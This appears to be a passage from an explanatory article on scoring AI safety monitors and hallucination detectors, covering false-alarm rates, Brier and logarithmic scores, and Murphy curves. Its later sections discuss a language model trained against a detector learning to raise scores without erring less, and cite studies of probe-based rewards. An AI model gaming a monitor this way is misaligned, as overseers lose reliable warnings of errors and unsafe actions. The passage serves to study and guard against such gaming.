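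Overall rates don't show where the alarms occur. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all cases but in 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack. All its correct alarms were also in Slack cases, so there is no evidence that it gives protection elsewhere.

For the web tasks, 23 safe cases were too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms because, without a threshold, it could not raise any alarms.

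Selecting a monitor by AUROC can also produce a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only where the false-positive rate was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% limit, the same approach lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

The audit does not report precision, but *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does, for language models that read the early steps of an agent's plan and predict whether it will end in something unethical. At a base rate of 8%, the open model Gemma 3 27B missed 14% of the unethical plans, but only 35% of its flags were right. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical plans. None of the models met the study's lenient standard of at least 70% precision and a miss rate of at most 25%.

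### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Detection at one false-positive rate describes the monitor for one kind of user, while a proper score covers many kinds at once. The cost-loss model shows this with a user who loses 1 if an unsafe output goes unflagged and pays *t* to check an output. This user should check whenever the probability that the output is unsafe exceeds *t*. Compared with a perfect forecast, a false alarm costs *t* and a miss costs 1 − *t*, because the user who misses an unsafe output loses 1 but saves the cost of checking.

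Suppose that a detector states a probability *p*, and consider users with every threshold from 0 to 1. If the output is correct, the users with thresholds below *p* check it for nothing. Their total cost is

∫₀ᵖ *t* d*t* = *p*²/2

If the output is a hallucination, the users with thresholds above *p* miss it, at a total cost of

∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)²/2

Both results are half the squared error. With *L*(*t*) for the average cost per output to a user with threshold *t*, it follows that

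Brier = 2 ∫₀¹ *L*(*t*) d*t*

The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss to users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, if a detector gives a correct output a 0.3 probability of being a hallucination, users with thresholds below 0.3 get a false alarm. Their losses add 0.045 to the average, and twice that is 0.09, or 0.3².

A Murphy curve plots 2*L*(*t*) against *t*, so the area under it is the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that a forecast whose curve is lower everywhere is better for every user and under every proper score. In their comparison of solar flare forecasts, the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecast was lower everywhere than the curve for the Korean one. When two curves cross, which forecast is better depends on the user.

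### The Murphy curve of the constructed detector

The constructed detector scored each of 1,000 answers 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and 200 of the answers were hallucinations. The set of flagged answers changes only when the threshold passes one of those scores, so the curve has four straight pieces.

| Threshold *t* | False alarms | Misses | Height of the curve | Area below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 800 | 0 | 1.6*t* | 0.0080 |
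| 0.1 to 0.5 | 142 | 42 | 0.084 + 0.2*t* | 0.0576 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 | 120 | 0.24 − 0.2*t* | 0.0400 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 200 | 0.4 − 0.4*t* | 0.0020 |

The areas add up to 0.1076, the detector's Brier score. The next table shows the curve on its side, with one block per 0.01 of height, and compares it with two other forecasts.

| Threshold | Murphy curve of the detector | Height | After recalibration | Always 0.2 |
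|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ████████ | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.15 | ███████████ | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | █████████████ | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.300 |
| 0.35 | ███████████████ | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.260 |
| 0.45 | █████████████████ | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.220 |
| 0.55 | █████████████ | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.180 |
| 0.65 | ███████████ | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.140 |
| 0.75 | █████████ | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
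| 0.85 | ███████ | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.95 | ██ | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The detector helps most at thresholds near 0.2, the base rate, where users without it would find it hardest to decide whether to check an answer. It doesn't help below 0.1, where users check everything anyway, or above 0.9, where they check nothing. Between 0.8 and 0.9 it does harm, because users with those thresholds check the answers that score 0.9, although only 80% of those answers are hallucinations.

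The curve also shows which users poor calibration affects. Recalibration changes the scores to 0.06, 0.39 and 0.80, and only users with a threshold between an old score and its replacement act differently. The areas between the two curves are 0.0011 for thresholds from 0.06 to 0.1, 0.0024 from 0.39 to 0.5, and 0.0010 from 0.8 to 0.9. These areas equal the three groups' shares of Murphy's reliability term. The miscalibration does not affect a user with a threshold of 0.3. Flores and colleagues note more generally that someone who uses a single threshold needs to know only whether the true probability is above or below it.

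### Scoring the range that matters

Operators usually care about only some thresholds. Suppose a hospital considers a missed error about 6 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to thresholds from 15% down to 5%. The hospital compares the constructed detector with a second one that sorts the same 1,000 answers into two groups of 500. The second detector scores one group 0.02, and 10 of those answers are hallucinations. It scores the other group 0.38, and 190 of those answers are hallucinations.

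| Measure | Constructed detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.108 | 0.128 |
| Average height of the Murphy curve, thresholds 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.115 | 0.080 |

The constructed detector has a better AUROC and Brier score, but the second detector is better for the hospital because it can clear half of the answers while missing only 10 hallucinations. Recalibrating the constructed detector would lower its average for the hospital only to 0.103.

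Flores and colleagues propose this kind of restricted average for medical tests. They fix how serious one type of error is relative to the other and vary the base rate between a lower and an upper bound. Because the plausible rates of a disease can differ by orders of magnitude, they average evenly over the logarithm of the odds. If the bounds are one case in 100 and one in 10,000, rates above and below one in 1,000 get about equal weight. The method would suit an agent monitor, whose operator may know the cost of a review fairly well but have little idea how often agents misbehave.

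Weather services have clear thresholds for some users. In Australia, the Bureau of Meteorology's outlook for emergency services changes from "nil thunderstorm" to "thunderstorms possible" at about a 10% chance and to "thunderstorms likely" at about 30%. A forecast that is excellent at 70% but poor at 10% would be of little use for that outlook. Loveday and colleagues therefore recommend a proper score that weights each threshold by its importance to users. An operator should fix those weights before seeing the results, since a vendor could otherwise choose the range of thresholds where its own product scores best.

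Proper scores are still unusual in work on agent monitors. *PreAct-Bench* compares models' risk ratings, from 0 to 5, with people's. It uses the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories by squaring the differences between cumulative probabilities. Most models gave extreme ratings, while people's were spread fairly evenly. Letting Qwen3-30B reason before answering brought its ratings closer to people's, improving the score from 0.43 to 0.25, but lowered its F1 from 0.80 to 0.59. The comparison measures agreement with human opinion, so it can't establish whether events given an 80% risk happened 80% of the time.

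### Confident misses

The logarithmic score is also an average over thresholds, but it gives each threshold a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). If the output is a hallucination, the total cost is then

∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *t*)) d*t* = ∫ₚ¹ d*t*/*t* = −ln *p*

The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001. The score therefore gives heavy weight to users who would act on even a tiny risk, and these users suffer most when a monitor wrongly rules out danger.

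Suppose the constructed detector gave its lowest group a score of 0.001 instead of 0.1, although 42 of the 700 answers in that group are hallucinations. The AUROC would stay the same, and the Brier score would rise only from 0.1076 to 0.1089. But the logarithmic score would rise from 0.359 to 0.484, close to the 0.500 for always stating the base rate, so the detector's skill on that score would fall from 28% to 3%.

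The Korean solar flare forecasts had a better Brier score than the Dublin ones but an infinite logarithmic score, because they gave a probability of zero to at least one outcome that occurred. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as an "unforgivable sin". His objection is reasonable for a monitor that rounds 0.0004 down to 0. But an operator who lets the monitor automatically clear a dangerous action may have good reason to penalize the mistake that severely.

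### When an average or a probability is not enough

A proper score can rank a useless monitor above a useful one when unsafe cases are very rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions are unsafe. One monitor scores those ten 1 and all the others 0.05, which separates the sessions perfectly. Another scores every session 0.02, so it can't distinguish safe from unsafe. The first has a Brier score of 0.0025 and the second 0.0014, where lower is better. The logarithmic score is also better for the second monitor, at 0.024 against 0.051. The first monitor ranks lower because its small errors on the 9,990 safe sessions add up to more than the second's large errors on the ten unsafe ones.

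Recalibration would reveal the difference between the good monitor and the useless one, because it would turn 0.05 into 0 and leave the useless monitor with no skill. Averaging only over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, where the good monitor makes no mistakes, would also reveal it. Both remedies require enough unsafe cases. With only ten, losing one or two can change the result, and an operator should read through the misses individually.

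Some monitors don't need to produce probabilities. A company that always stops an agent when its score crosses a fixed threshold needs the per-session detection and false-positive rates at that threshold, and an estimate of the base rate. Gao's method of setting a threshold uses only the order of the safe scores, so it works as well for scores from −40 to 300 as for probabilities. Calibration becomes useful when the consequences of an error vary between tasks, when the base rate changes, or when several teams want to set their own thresholds.

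### When the model learns from the monitor

Developers can train a language model to get better scores from a detector, and this may change the relationship between score and truth. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect the clouds. Suppose the model whose answers the constructed detector scores were trained to write so that every answer scored 0.1, but it still made the same factual errors. The detector would report a 10% risk for every answer, while 20% would still be hallucinations. The 6% hallucination rate measured earlier for that score would no longer apply.

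Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards from probes. When the monitor flagged a claim, the model could keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored the repair. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. Hallucinations fell by 58% with the monitor running and the best of 32 repairs chosen each time, and by 10% with the trained model on its own.

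The researchers found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer. The reward probes also selected good repairs about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. But training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that further training could change the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro also both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the grades would not reveal whether the model had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers also checked answers by hand.

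A detector's score can rise much faster than accuracy. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a model for interpreting remote-sensing images that was trained using a hallucination detector. The part of the reward for avoiding hallucinations rose from about 0.14 to over 0.90, while the share of revisions that made an answer more correct rose only from about 30% to about 60%. The two numbers measure different things, so a reward of 0.90 doesn't mean 90% accuracy, and the gap doesn't prove that the model deceived the detector.

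Developers can guard against this by labelling new outputs after every round of training and measuring calibration and the detection rate again. They can also keep a second detector out of training. If scores on the training detector improve much more than scores on the second, the model may have learned to improve its scores on the training detector without hallucinating less.

A rain gauge measures rainfall whether or not anyone issued a warning, but when a monitor blocks an agent's action, nobody sees whether the action would have been harmful. The record then includes the harmful actions the monitor missed but not the outcomes of the actions it blocked, so the operator can't calculate precision from it. The operator could get the missing outcomes by replaying a random sample of blocked sessions in a sandbox, where the actions have no real effect.
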